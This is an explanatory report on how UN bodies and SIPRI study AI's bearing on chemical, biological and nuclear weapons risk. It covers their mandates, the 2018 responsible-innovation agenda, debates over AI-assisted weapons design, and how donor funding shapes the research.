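# UN research programmes on AI and chemical, biological and nuclear risk: UNIDIR, UNODA and UNICRI

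## The UN bodies involved and how AI bears on chemical, biological and nuclear risk

Several United Nations bodies study how artificial intelligence (AI) may change the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) writes about AI and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) ran a three-year project with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which is not part of the UN, on the misuse of civilian AI. The UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) trains officials to deal with dangerous materials and has worked with the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre on how terrorists might use AI.

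It is doubtful whether this work reaches the people who build AI. According to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, UNODA and SIPRI started their project because their earlier work had found that civilian AI researchers and engineers were too often unaware that others could misuse their technology in ways that threaten peace, and unsure what they could do about it. Most of these researchers and engineers work for companies or universities, and few have a professional reason to read a disarmament paper.

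### The five institutions

UNODA is an office of the UN Secretariat, so its staff work for the Secretary-General. It began in 1982 as the Department for Disarmament Affairs and has had its present name since 2007. A High Representative, currently Izumi Nakamitsu, heads it. Its staff serve states by preparing meetings, briefing diplomats and keeping treaty processes running, but governments make the decisions. The office cannot license products, fine companies or order states to act.

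UNIDIR has some independence from the UN Secretariat. According to a UN history of the institute, France proposed it in 1978, and it opened in Geneva in 1980 within UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute. Two years later the General Assembly made it autonomous. The Assembly approved its statute in *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984) by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the institute's trustees, who are the members of his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters. According to UNIDIR, the trustees set general directives and review the work plan and budget, and the director reports to the General Assembly every year. In the General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), states repeated that they want a "stand-alone, autonomous institution"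 and expressed concern that it depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions.

UNICRI belongs to a different part of the UN, which deals with crime. Its predecessor, the UN Social Defence Research Institute, opened in Rome in 1968. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN's main body for economic and social affairs, adopted the present *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* on 24 May 1989. UNICRI's *Governing Body* describes a board with seats for seven elected members, who serve in a personal capacity, and four officials: the institute's director and representatives of the Secretary-General, the UN Development Programme and Italy as host country. The board reports to ECOSOC through the UN's crime commission. According to UNICRI's *Mission and Statute*, the institute's task is to help governments and other organisations write and carry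 out better policies on crime prevention and justice. It can train prosecutors to build a case over a chemical attack, but it has no police powers and cannot bring cases itself. The Netherlands hosts its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. A Dutch government page, NL Host Nation's *United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute*, lists counter-terrorism and the risks and benefits of technology among the institute's fields.

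The UN Counter-Terrorism Centre began in 2011 with funding from Saudi Arabia. In 2017 the General Assembly created the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, led by an Under-Secretary-General, and the centre has been part of it since. The centre helps states carry out the UN's counter-terrorism strategy, mostly through training and advice, and works in a country only with the government's agreement.

SIPRI is an independent foundation with its own governing board, not a UN body. The Swedish parliament decided on its creation in 1966. SIPRI takes part in the UN work as UNODA's partner. The project's main publication, SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, states that its findings are the views of its authors and do not reflect the institutional views of SIPRI, UNODA or the European Union, which funded the project. UNODA has therefore not committed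 itself to the recommendations, although the project bears its name.

None of the five UN bodies can bind a state or a company. The General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, and the bodies that report to it have no more power than it has. The weapons treaties require states to pass laws against prohibited activity on their territory, so a rule that started as a UN recommendation would reach an AI developer indirectly, through a national parliament or regulator. The UN bodies have tried this route and have also tried to persuade developers directly.

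The legal standing of UNIDIR and UNICRI is under discussion. As part of a general reform of the UN for its eightieth anniversary, Secretary-General António Guterres planned in the United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025) to fold UNIDIR into UNODA and UNICRI into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and promised that both would keep their research independence. The wording had softened by the following summer. In UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), the institute said it was ready for closer "strategic alignment" with UNODA so long as it kept the autonomy in its statute. Its trustees, in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), likewise wrote of integrating efforts, which falls well short of a merger. UNICRI was still running exercises under its own name in July 2026. The outcome matters for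 the research because an office that services negotiations has more reason than an institute with its own trustees to avoid findings that embarrass a negotiating state.

### The weapons, the treaties and the meaning of dual-use

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The term covers materials as well as weapons, and accidents as well as attacks, so it includes both a leak from a chlorine tank and a nuclear warhead. "Radiological" refers to radioactive material spread without a nuclear explosion.

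The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspection body, so a government that suspects another of cheating can do little more than ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and their use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends out inspectors. UNIDIR planned to work on weaknesses in both arrangements in 2026, through an initiative to strengthen the CWC's checks on industry and a design for a mechanism to verify biological disarmament. Its reason was that it judged the chemical and biological threat the worst since the end of the cold war, with chemical weapons in use in Ukraine and the underlying technology easier to get.

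The text of these bans already covers weapons developed with AI. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a set of briefs for the European Union and its member states, that a state that develops a chemical weapon breaches the CWC whether or not it used AI. Detecting the breach is harder. Inspectors have their best chance once a programme is large, with munitions to fill and store and troops to train. AI would mostly be used long before that, on ordinary computers, in what looks like ordinary research.

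This is the problem of dual-use, a term whose meaning has broadened. SIPRI traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also have peaceful purposes. Export-control officials now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates it has come to mean any technology with a good main purpose and a possible harmful use that its makers did not intend, such as political manipulation or cybercrime. Nearly all AI is dual-use in this widest sense, so the label is of little help to a company deciding which of its products need care.

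Civilian AI is AI that people research, build or sell for non-military purposes, including chatbots and the general-purpose models behind them. Military AI is AI that armed forces commission or adopt for tasks such as finding targets, sifting intelligence and planning supplies. Diplomats have mostly discussed the two separately. The talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on responsible military AI covered only military systems. Military use was outside the scope of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, so its negotiators largely left out the question of how people might weaponise civilian AI. Neither setting is well suited to addressing a commercial model that helps someone work towards a chemical weapon, although UN disarmament policy has covered civilian innovation since the Secretary-General's 2018 agenda.

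### How AI bears on these weapons

The most familiar worry concerns general-purpose models, which are trained on a large share of the public internet. They can explain published science, help plan a project and answer as many follow-up questions as a user asks. This adds little for a state with its own laboratories, but it might help a small group without training a good deal. The model could serve as what Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chemical section of the briefs by Reinhold and colleagues, calls "a guiding hand".

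How much that would help such groups depends on what stops them, which Blum thinks is mostly the later, practical stages. He cites Islamic State, which had money and territory and produced a chemical agent of rather poor quality, but never used it to much effect. Advice can make some of this work easier, and Blum expects AI to reduce the knowledge needed. He also worries that developers cannot fully filter out such advice. They can make a model refuse a direct request for a weapon, but it is much harder to make it detect a harmful purpose behind a question that a farmer or an industrial chemist might ask in the same words.

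Other AI models work on molecules, proteins or genomes instead of text. Drug companies use these specialised models to propose new compounds and predict which will be safe. Disarmament experts became interested in them because of a 2022 experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, with King's College London and the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute for protection against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The company had a generative model that designed drug molecules with low toxicity. The researchers reversed this aim and had the model look for highly toxic molecules, using a known nerve agent as the template. It generated 40,000 molecules. Most were new, and some were predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent.

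Those molecules existed only in a computer, and their toxicity was a prediction. The researchers kept the list secret for security reasons, which was surely right, but it means nobody outside the team can check how many of the 40,000 would be as poisonous as predicted. SIPRI cites the experiment as a sign that AI might introduce new ways to inflict harm. Blum, who responded to it in the same journal within three months, remains less alarmed. He argues that a terrorist group would be wasting its resources on a new compound, because it would still have to develop, make and test it with no assurance that it works, and existing agents are toxic enough.

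Others go further than Blum and dismiss the concern. Vijay Pande, who runs a life-sciences investment fund, objected that toxic molecules are easy to find, which is part of why drug design is hard, and that an AI that finds more of them is neither new nor frightening. I think Blum's reply is the stronger argument.

Toxicity is a matter of degree, and a weapon also needs physical properties that few poisons have. Even with all their laboratories, the cold-war powers produced fewer than ten agents in significant quantities, which suggests that an effective chemical weapon may be about as hard to design as an effective drug. If so, a list of 40,000 candidates is less alarming, but a tool that sped up drug design could also speed up the design of chemical weapons.

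The experiment leaves most questions about chemical risk unanswered, because AI might help at stages other than the search for a molecule. In January 2025, Blum wrote that he knew of no real case of AI use in a chemical weapons programme and no public study devoted to the chemical risk. AI developers had looked mainly at biology, which OpenAI justified in September 2024 by saying that biological threats have the lowest barriers to entry. Blum called that "highly debateable and probably wrong", because attackers have used chemical weapons more often than any other weapon of mass destruction in recent years.

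According to SIPRI, AI researchers tend to be very worried that models will lower the knowledge barrier to designing, acquiring and using biological weapons. Biosecurity specialists answer that an attacker also needs intent, practical ability and money, and that past state programmes showed these weapons are difficult and expensive to produce. SIPRI attributes part of the disagreement to familiarity, since AI experts see what is new in the model while specialists in a field compare it with earlier technologies that also caused alarm. The biosecurity argument is strong against the claim that information alone is enough to make a weapon. It is weaker against a system that could also help with planning and problem-solving, and how far models can do that changes with each generation.

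Blum expects a government that wanted a secret chemical programme to exploit civilian advances, because it could hardly compete with drug and AI companies for skilled staff. It could do so through theft, pressure on domestic firms or apparently harmless scientific cooperation. He considers young companies the most exposed because they have little money for security and many will fail. A buyer with bad intentions could keep a failing company running as a front without the staff knowing. This would complicate UN efforts to reach industry, since the firms most in need of a warning may be small and little known.

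The nuclear debate has centred on command and control, meaning the sensors, communication lines and people a state uses to detect an attack and decide how to respond. Alice Saltini, who wrote the nuclear section for Reinhold and colleagues, sees possible gains in intelligence and situational awareness. She also sees risks from unreliable systems, cyberattacks and decisions that depart from what the humans in charge intended, any of which could contribute to a catastrophic escalation. This can happen without terrorism or misuse if a government installs a system for sensible reasons and it fails in a crisis. The United Nations advisory board already sees a growing risk of nuclear miscalculation.

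AI may also help inspectors and export-control officers enforce the treaties. They face more satellite images, sensor readings and trade records than any staff can read through, and software that finds patterns could direct them to the sites or shipments that deserve a closer look. It could, for example, help them spot the front companies that worry Blum, whose purchases might look harmless one by one. For now, such software is more useful for choosing where to look than for proving what happened. Engineers usually cannot explain how a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, arrived at a particular answer, and a government is unlikely to accuse another of breaking a treaty on the strength of a result that nobody can explain.

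The five institutions give this subject different amounts of attention. UNODA and SIPRI treat weapons as one of many dangers of civilian AI, while much of UNICRI's work on CBRN materials concerns preparation, investigation and prosecution, whether or not AI is involved.

| Body | Main audience | Form of output | Kind of AI risk studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODA | Diplomats; in its project with SIPRI, AI students, engineers and companies | Support for negotiations, workshops, teaching material, podcast and blog | Misuse of civilian AI |
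| UNIDIR | Diplomats and government officials | Studies, conferences, courses, online policy databases | AI in nuclear decisions; AI and chemical and biological weapons; military AI |
| UNICRI | Police, prosecutors and other national officials | Training, exercises, handbooks, studies | Criminal and terrorist use of AI |
| UN Counter-Terrorism Centre | Counter-terrorism officials | Training, advice, joint studies with UNICRI | Terrorist use of AI |
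| SIPRI | Officials and experts in AI governance; AI practitioners | Research reports, expert dialogues, workshops | Risks of civilian AI to peace and security; military AI |

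## How responsible innovation entered UN disarmament policy in 2018

UNODA's attempts to reach AI engineers go back to one sentence in the United Nations' *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), the disarmament agenda that Secretary-General António Guterres launched on 24 May that year. The agenda is a "non-paper", a diplomatic term for a text that puts ideas forward without committing anyone to them, and Guterres wrote in the foreword that he did not mean to impose measures on states. Many governments contributed ideas, but they did not negotiate the wording or vote on it. He could therefore include proposals that would have struggled to win consensus, and governments were free to ignore them.

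### The agenda and its promise to scientists

The agenda has five parts. In the first, Guterres argues that disarmament matters more in what he calls a new cold war. The next three parts are "Disarmament to save humanity", which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and outer space; "Disarmament that saves lives", which covers conventional arms; and "Disarmament for future generations", which covers new technology. The last part covers partnerships, including with companies. Short arguments are followed by "actions" that Guterres says he or a UN body will take.

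Guterres begins the part on technology with the worry that research is advancing faster than the rules. He says it may be unclear which person is responsible for an attack by an autonomous weapon, and that hypersonic missiles might unsettle relations between rival states. He adds that synthetic biology and genome editing might make prohibited weapons easier to obtain and use, and that 3D printing might help controlled items spread unnoticed. He discusses AI mostly in a separate passage on autonomous weapons. The drug-design experiment that linked AI to chemical weapons came four years later.

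Guterres took the atomic scientists as his model for responsible innovation. After Hiroshima, scientists and engineers sought to avert the dangers they had helped to create. In 1955, an appeal by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein started a movement against nuclear weapons that former members of the Manhattan Project joined. Others later warned of nuclear winter, worked out how to verify that civilian nuclear and chemical plants were not serving weapons programmes, and investigated alleged attacks with banned weapons. Guterres saw a parallel in the roboticists and entrepreneurs who were speaking out against autonomous weapons. He wanted industry and academia to have a larger role in making policy.

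In the one-sentence action that follows, Guterres undertakes to work with "scientists, engineers and industry" to promote "responsible innovation", so that people put new science and technology to peaceful use. The action also covers "the responsible dissemination of knowledge", and all of this must conform to the principles and objectives of the United Nations. The clause on knowledge is most relevant to chemical and biological weapons, where a published method can be dangerous in itself.

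The agenda does not number this action or assign it to a UN body. Elsewhere in the same part, Guterres asks UNODA to organise an exchange between states on how they review the legality of new weapons, and asks UNIDIR to produce studies and bring together governments, researchers and companies. For responsible innovation, he names only himself. The action has no deadline, budget or measure of success, and it mentions no company. "Scientists, engineers and industry" could mean anyone from a graduate student to a chip manufacturer. Brehm (2019), in *Envisioning Sustainable Security*, a paper for the British campaign group Article 36, pointed out that Guterres did not explain what he meant by "responsible innovation".

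### Where the idea came from

The term had a fairly settled meaning among people who study research policy. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework in the journal *Research Policy* that many funders and universities have since used. It has four elements. Anticipation means asking early on what a piece of research might lead to, including uses nobody intends. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own assumptions and interests. Inclusion means hearing from people outside the laboratory, among them the public. Responsiveness means changing or stopping the work in response to what the other three reveal.

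Stilgoe and his co-authors drew on a British climate-engineering project. Its researchers wanted to fly a balloon with a long hose as a step towards studying how to spray particles into the upper atmosphere. The research council that paid for the project made them satisfy an outside panel first. The panel asked for more work on the wider implications and on public opinion. The researchers dropped the flight in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. They had to take the panel's questions seriously because the council could withhold permission, a power that UN officials do not have over AI companies.

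A group of chemists from 24 countries had already drawn up The Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015, with support from the OPCW. The guidelines are meant as a basis for universities, companies and professional societies to write their own codes of conduct. Under the guidelines, teachers and practitioners should know that chemicals can be used as weapons or to make them. They also cover safety, security, accountability and oversight.

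The best-known equivalent for biologists, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, came after the agenda. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a global network of science academies completed them in 2021, building on a model code that China and Pakistan had proposed to members of the BWC. The ten principles ask scientists and their institutions to weigh the risk of misuse throughout a project, from funding to publication. Neither set of guidelines is binding, but both supplement treaties and national laws that make it a crime for scientists to help make a weapon. Chemists also work with licences and declarations for certain substances. Few comparable controls cover the code and data that AI engineers handle.

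In an essay for ORF, an Indian think tank, Charles Ovink, the UNODA official who later worked on the project with SIPRI, argued that life scientists recognise the danger of misuse partly because they have long dealt with arms control experts. He added that AI researchers have no such history, and that some hesitate to join arms control discussions at all.

### The case for going to researchers directly

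SIPRI researchers Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards made the fullest early argument for bringing responsible innovation to the AI sector in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (2020). The report covers the military use of AI, including civilian research that ends up in weapons. The German Foreign Office funded it, and Ovink peer-reviewed it.

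They describe arms control as a three-step process in which states identify a problem with a weapon, agree on limits, and impose those limits on their own industry and universities. AI makes each step harder. It has many military uses, only some of them dangerous, so states cannot easily agree on what the problem is. Disarmament bodies are divided by type of weapon, but AI could affect every type. Research also moves faster than diplomacy. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014 and by 2020 still disagreed on what such a weapon was. China, Russia and the United States had little faith in one another's commitment to arms control and wanted no limits on a technology in which they were competing.

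In 2018 the members of the same convention refused to keep science and technology as a separate agenda item. A diplomat whom Brehm cites called the difficulty of acting early a "Catch-22", since new technology always seems either too distant to discuss or so close that states no longer want to restrain it.

Researchers can act while a system is being designed, a stage that treaties rarely reach. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI give the example of a Soviet warning system that reported an American missile attack in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A warning system built on machine learning could make the same mistake, and because such software is opaque, a fault might go unnoticed until commanders had only minutes to decide. The system's designers make choices about reliability and transparency years before diplomats hear of it. The SIPRI researchers suggest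 that developers assess the likely effects of their work, build in fail-safe mechanisms and take precautions in what they publish. The researchers expect talks on responsible innovation to be less politicised than formal negotiations, because the talks need not end in binding rules.

Ovink extends the argument to civilian AI. Algorithms and data are hard to stop at a border, companies guard their code as a trade secret, and people in many countries have the skill and equipment to repurpose a model. If so, governments would learn about many risks only from the people who make the technology. The case is strong on who has the knowledge but weaker on what they will do with it, because a company that understands a danger may still have commercial reasons to release the product.

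### The objection that nobody enforces it

Brehm took up this weakness in 2019. Companies were then publishing many AI ethics guidelines, and she cited an analysis that found much virtue signalling and few means of enforcement. A company can use such guidelines to deflect criticism without giving up any control over its technology. Engineers also disagree about what is ethical, as she noted of the disputes over Google's work for the US military and Amazon's sale of facial recognition to the police. Employees can sometimes enforce a standard themselves, as when Google decided in 2018 not to renew its military contract after staff protested. But that depended on organised staff and heavy publicity, and a small drug-design firm is unlikely to attract such publicity.

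Her larger point is that states bear the main responsibility for controlling weapons technology, because they claim a monopoly on the use of force. When diplomats stress that innovation happens in companies and universities, they say little about the public money and incentives that governments use to speed up military research. They may also ask too much of innovators, who can manage the risks of their own experiments but have much less control over what others later do with the results.

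Brehm sees a retreat from earlier UN positions. At its 1978 special session on disarmament, the General Assembly described competition to refine weapons as a threat to peace, and a decade later it still wanted to prevent the military use of scientific advances. Guterres wrote in the 2018 agenda that the faster development of new weapon technologies "is not bad per se", because greater precision can save lives. Brehm fears that talk of responsible innovation displaces the question of whether a weapon should exist at all.

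That fear is better founded for conventional and nuclear arms than for chemical and biological ones, because most states have already banned the latter. The remaining risk is that a researcher unknowingly helps someone break the ban, and talking with researchers is a reasonable way to reduce it. The point about enforcement applies to every kind of weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that responsible innovation has no common standards or enforcement mechanisms. They present it as a complement to arms control, which it could help by producing principles for states to take up. They suggest attaching it to export controls. Universities and companies that deal in sensitive technology already have compliance programmes, with training and staff who check whether a transfer needs a licence. If the same office also handled ethical review, questions about misuse would come up during a procedure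 that people have to complete by law.

This answer is sensible but limited. An export check would catch the sale of a specialised model to a suspicious buyer abroad, but it would not stop a chatbot user in the company's own country from getting help with a toxin, because nothing crosses a border. It also requires a compliance office, which large firms can afford more easily than the young companies that Blum considers most exposed.

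The SIPRI researchers addressed most of their other recommendations to governments. They asked states to consult the AI sector in arms control talks, pay for education, and send officials with military and arms control expertise into existing initiatives on responsible AI. Those initiatives mostly left out military uses, and the researchers wanted companies and universities to add peace and security to them rather than start new ones.

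### What the UN did with the promise

The UN turned the agenda into an implementation plan, which it publishes on the web page *Securing our common future, An Agenda for Disarmament*. Each action has a space for its status and for the states or regional organisations that volunteer as "champions" or "supporters". Volunteers agree to take a leading role, through money, political commitments or active work. Only UN staff support an action that has no volunteers. The page gives 5 November 2021 as the date of its last update, so it is a poor guide to later developments.

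In one early effort to carry out the promise, 40 young engineers and innovators from the telecoms company Vodafone joined two online workshops that September, according to UNODA's *Young industry practitioners discuss how to innovate responsibly* (2021). UNODA called the series Responsible Innovation for a Secure Environment (RISE) and linked it to the 2018 agenda. The participants worked through scenarios and debated who is responsible when an autonomous system makes a mistake, the effects of biased training data, and what happens when someone turns general-purpose technology into a weapon.

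UNODA's account covers what the participants discussed and reports no change in how Vodafone develops products. Two workshops could hardly be expected to produce such a change, but the agenda set no measure of success, so the only result to report is that they were held. The topics were broad, and those UNODA lists do not include chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to UNODA, other workshops for young AI practitioners covered the validation and transparency of AI systems and the role individual developers can play. UNODA also credits Ovink with work on responsible innovation at universities in New York, Umeå, Paris, Tokyo and Singapore.

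Guterres had also promised in the agenda to report to the General Assembly on science and technology. He delivered the first report, requested by a resolution that India had led, in July 2018. It covered AI, biology, chemistry, missiles, space and other areas, and concentrated on weapons that armed forces could field within five years. Brehm warned that this may be too late, because once research has produced a particular weapon, the chance for meaningful disarmament action may be shrinking fast. She also doubted that annual reports on fast-moving research would slow it down.

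The reports show that the UN treats civilian technology carefully. In the 2020 edition (United Nations, 2020), Guterres wrote that efforts to govern new weapons must not hamper any state's growth and innovation. Governments have kept the series going, and world leaders renewed the request in their 2024 declaration, the Pact for the Future. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, a page that tracks this commitment, names UNODA as the lead body and marks the 2025 report as complete, with a deadline of 20 August. The UN can evidently assign a report, set a deadline and check that it was finished, but a change in how engineers work is much harder to check.

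In July 2023 Guterres returned to responsible innovation in his New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief for member states. According to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General’s Policy Brief*, an analysis from a civil society project on digital policy, the brief contains 12 sets of recommendations. One set covers both promoting responsible innovation and preventing the weaponisation of emerging domains, and includes a call for governance frameworks. Guterres had given responsible innovation an action of its own in 2018, but the 2023 brief put it under the same heading as measures that only governments can take.

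SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security* traces UNODA and SIPRI's EU-funded project on civilian AI to the Secretary-General's position of 2018. UNODA has since found company partners that the agenda did not name. In September 2025, according to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly*, it joined Google DeepMind and Seoul National University for a conference session on robots that learn. Boulanin and Ovink, author and reviewer of the 2020 study, wrote the EU-funded project's final report with Jules Palayer. They had by then concluded that self-governance by the AI sector would not be enough.

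## Who pays for the research and what that does to its subjects

Governments pay for most of this research through voluntary donations. The UN's regular budget, to which every member state must contribute, covers only a small part. Donors usually say in advance what their money is for, so they can influence which subjects are studied.

### From a donor's offer to a work plan

The funding of UNODA and SIPRI's project on civilian AI followed the usual steps. The EU's High Representative for foreign affairs proposed it, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, approved the money in November 2022. The text sent for adoption, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022), set the sum at €1,782,285.71 and left the details of the activities to an annex. The European Commission then had to conclude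 a contribution agreement with UNODA, which started a 36-month period. UNODA and SIPRI had to send the EU a joint report every quarter, and the Council based its evaluation on these reports.

The Council also defined the project's subject. It wanted civilian AI researchers and companies to do more to stop "irresponsible actors" from diverting or misusing their work. The project could not establish "any new standards, principles or regulation" or enter areas that belong to the member states. UNODA and SIPRI could therefore use the money to teach engineers about misuse, but not to draft rules for AI companies.

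A week later, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2320* (2022) funded a UNIDIR project called "Unlocking Innovation: Enabling Technologies and International Security". The first part of the project was to monitor trends in science and technology and make them better known. The European Union provided €1,234,011 and again attached a detailed description. UNIDIR was to work under the responsibility of the High Representative, which is normal for a contractor but unusual for an institute that is autonomous under its statute.

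UNIDIR also has a programme of work for the whole institute, which its trustees adopt in June for the following year, and staff then work out detailed costs. According to the United Nations report on their 2026 meetings, the trustees endorsed two budgets for 2027, a baseline of $15 million and an "optimal" one of $18.5 million. The figures for 2026 were $12.6 million and $16.9 million. So the trustees approve more work than UNIDIR can be sure of paying for, and donors largely decide how much of it happens.

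UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre also depend on donors. Saudi Arabia and Japan supported their joint studies of terrorist use of AI. The EU pays for UNICRI's CBRN network, through which officials in partner countries prepare for accidents and attacks.

### UNIDIR's accounts for 2025

UNIDIR received $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million in 2024, because many states had become more cautious about funding. It spent $13.6 million, slightly more than in 2024, and covered the shortfall with money left over from earlier years.

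UNIDIR received an annual grant, or subvention, of $786,422 from the UN's regular budget, about 6% of its revenue. More than nine-tenths of what it spent from this grant paid for the director and the executive officer. The rest paid for briefings to the UN's regional groups and three events in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, so the researchers had to be paid from other funds.

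Most of UNIDIR's donor revenue in 2025 came with conditions. UNIDIR classes 44% of it as tightly earmarked and 49% as softly earmarked, the latter meaning that the donor chose a programme but left UNIDIR some freedom within it. Only 7%, or $909,856, was unearmarked. At UNIDIR's average spending of about $177,000 per full-time position, that would pay for roughly five of its 77 positions. In 2024, 59% was tightly earmarked, 36% softly earmarked and 5% unearmarked, so UNIDIR had somewhat more freedom in 2025, but less money.

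Voluntary contributions came to $11.07 million after refunds. The percentages below are arithmetic from UNIDIR's list of donors.

| Donor | Contribution in 2025 | Share of voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $2,026,287 | 18% |
| Germany | $1,966,585 | 18% |
| Switzerland | $952,639 | 9% |
| Norway | $930,462 | 8% |
| Italy | $920,408 | 8% |
| Canada | $751,949 | 7% |
| Five permanent members of the Security Council, together | $858,940 | 8% |
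| Microsoft | $250,000 | 2% |

UNIDIR had 44 donors in 2025, but the five largest gave about 61% of the money. The EU and 13 of its member states together gave about 63%. UNIDIR often points out that all five permanent members of the Security Council support it, which helps politically because China and Russia might otherwise dismiss it as a Western think tank. Their financial support is small. China gave $20,000, Russia gave $100,000, and the United States gave $149,589 but received $299,830 in refunds.

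For 2027, UNIDIR projected revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million, a deficit of $4.2 million that would reduce its balance from $10.6 million to $6.4 million. The estimate was deliberately cautious, and the outlook soon improved. The trustees heard that by the middle of 2026 UNIDIR had received $13.2 million from 36 donors, compared with $7.8 million from 21 donors in 2025, and that a surge in demand had allowed it to start a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Even so, such a large swing within a few months makes it hard to plan research that takes several years.

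### How far donors steer the work

The clearest case of a donor affecting a subject concerns biological weapons. UNIDIR runs a database of the measures states have taken to implement the BWC domestically. In January 2026 the director told the trustees that this project had suffered most from the fall in revenue and had to return almost $1.4 million, nearly twice the annual subvention, to its original donor. The United Nations report does not name the donor. UNIDIR's accounts for 2025 show refunds of only $303,023, nearly all to the United States, and do not link them to any project.

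The donor could damage work on the database by taking back its money, because UNIDIR had little unrestricted funding to replace it. Nothing suggests that the donor disliked what the database contained. Research also suffers when no donor wants to fund a subject, but the accounts don't show this because the study never starts.

In its 2024 annual report, UNIDIR described unstable voluntary funding and the yearly decline in unearmarked money as "a risk to the autonomy and sustainability" of its research. UNIDIR was asking for a larger subvention at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The warning is still credible, because UNIDIR depends on donations and had at least as strong a reason not to suggest that its donors threaten its independence.

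The EU deserves more attention here than any company. It was UNIDIR's largest donor in 2025, paid for UNODA and SIPRI's project, and finances UNICRI's CBRN network. The three programmes have separate mandates and boards, but a change in EU priorities could affect all of them at once. EU funding may also help explain the emphasis on the misuse of civilian AI, which European governments can discuss without discussing their own armed forces, though UNODA and SIPRI had their own reasons for choosing the subject.

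There is less sign that funders influence the findings. In their final report for the EU-funded project, Boulanin and his co-authors at SIPRI and UNODA criticised major AI companies as inconsistent in their efforts and "unevenly transparent" about how they manage risk. They also called for government intervention and minimum standards across the AI community, although the Council had said that the project itself should not set standards.

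This is only a weak test of independence. The EU had already passed its own AI law, so a report that asked governments to intervene would hardly have embarrassed it. The report also names no company as a funder, so its criticism of the industry does not show how researchers behave when a company is paying.

The worry about company money therefore applies mainly to UNIDIR. Microsoft was the only company on its list of donors for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when it gave another $30,000. Microsoft and UNIDIR also jointly started the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), UNIDIR's series of meetings with technology companies. Microsoft's money makes up 2% of voluntary contributions, so losing it would not do much harm to UNIDIR as a whole. But $250,000 would cover one or two positions for a year at UNIDIR's average cost, and a small project could depend on it. People on such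 a project might well hesitate to criticise Microsoft's products, even if nobody asked them to hold back.

UNIDIR's accounts cannot confirm or rule this out, because they list what each donor gave and what UNIDIR spent on salaries, travel and so on, but not which donor paid for which study. They show, for example, that the security and technology programme had 20.5 positions in 2025 and the weapons of mass destruction programme had 10. Donors may have preferred technology, or UNIDIR may have judged it more urgent. If UNIDIR published who paid for each study and how much they gave, that would answer much of the question of whether funding affects what it studies. To find out whether researchers soften their criticism, someone would have to compare drafts with published texts, or compare what UNIDIR writes about Microsoft with what it writes about companies that give it nothing.

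UNIDIR relies on its statute, its trustees and the number of its donors to protect its independence. The statute gives it a legal ground to refuse instructions, and the trustees can reject a programme of work that too obviously serves one donor. Both help against open pressure, but neither can fund a subject that donors ignore. Having 44 donors gives less protection than it might seem, because so many of them contribute very little. A larger share of unconditional funding would be a better safeguard, and UNIDIR has repeatedly asked for it.

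### What the UN's reform and cash shortage have changed

The UN80 reform, which Guterres launched in March 2025, is partly a response to the UN's shortage of cash to meet its commitments, according to *La ONU fusiona dos agencias de aprendizaje*, a September 2026 report by the Spanish news agency EFE. The reform provides for an average spending cut of 15% in 2026 and staff cuts of up to 20% in some areas.

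The revised UN budget for 2026 cut UNIDIR's subvention by 20%, to about $629,000, although UNIDIR had argued that it should be exempt. The subvention no longer covers the director and the executive officer, who cost about $719,000 in 2025. UNIDIR will have to make up the small difference, which makes even its leadership partly dependent on donors. The money may come from its few unearmarked donations or from the overhead it charges on other donations, normally 13%.

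Before the crisis, UNIDIR had hoped for a larger subvention. At the General Assembly's request, UNODA assessed the institute's needs and found that the subvention should pay for five more posts: a deputy director, three heads of programme and a head of communications and partnerships. The trustees supported an increase in the report of their 2025 meetings (United Nations (2025)). In January 2026 they agreed with the director that it was a bad time to ask for another $1.3 million. UNIDIR is leaving the deputy director post vacant to save money. If the regular budget had paid for permanent heads of programme, UNIDIR could have kept its expertise on a subject between donor-funded projects.

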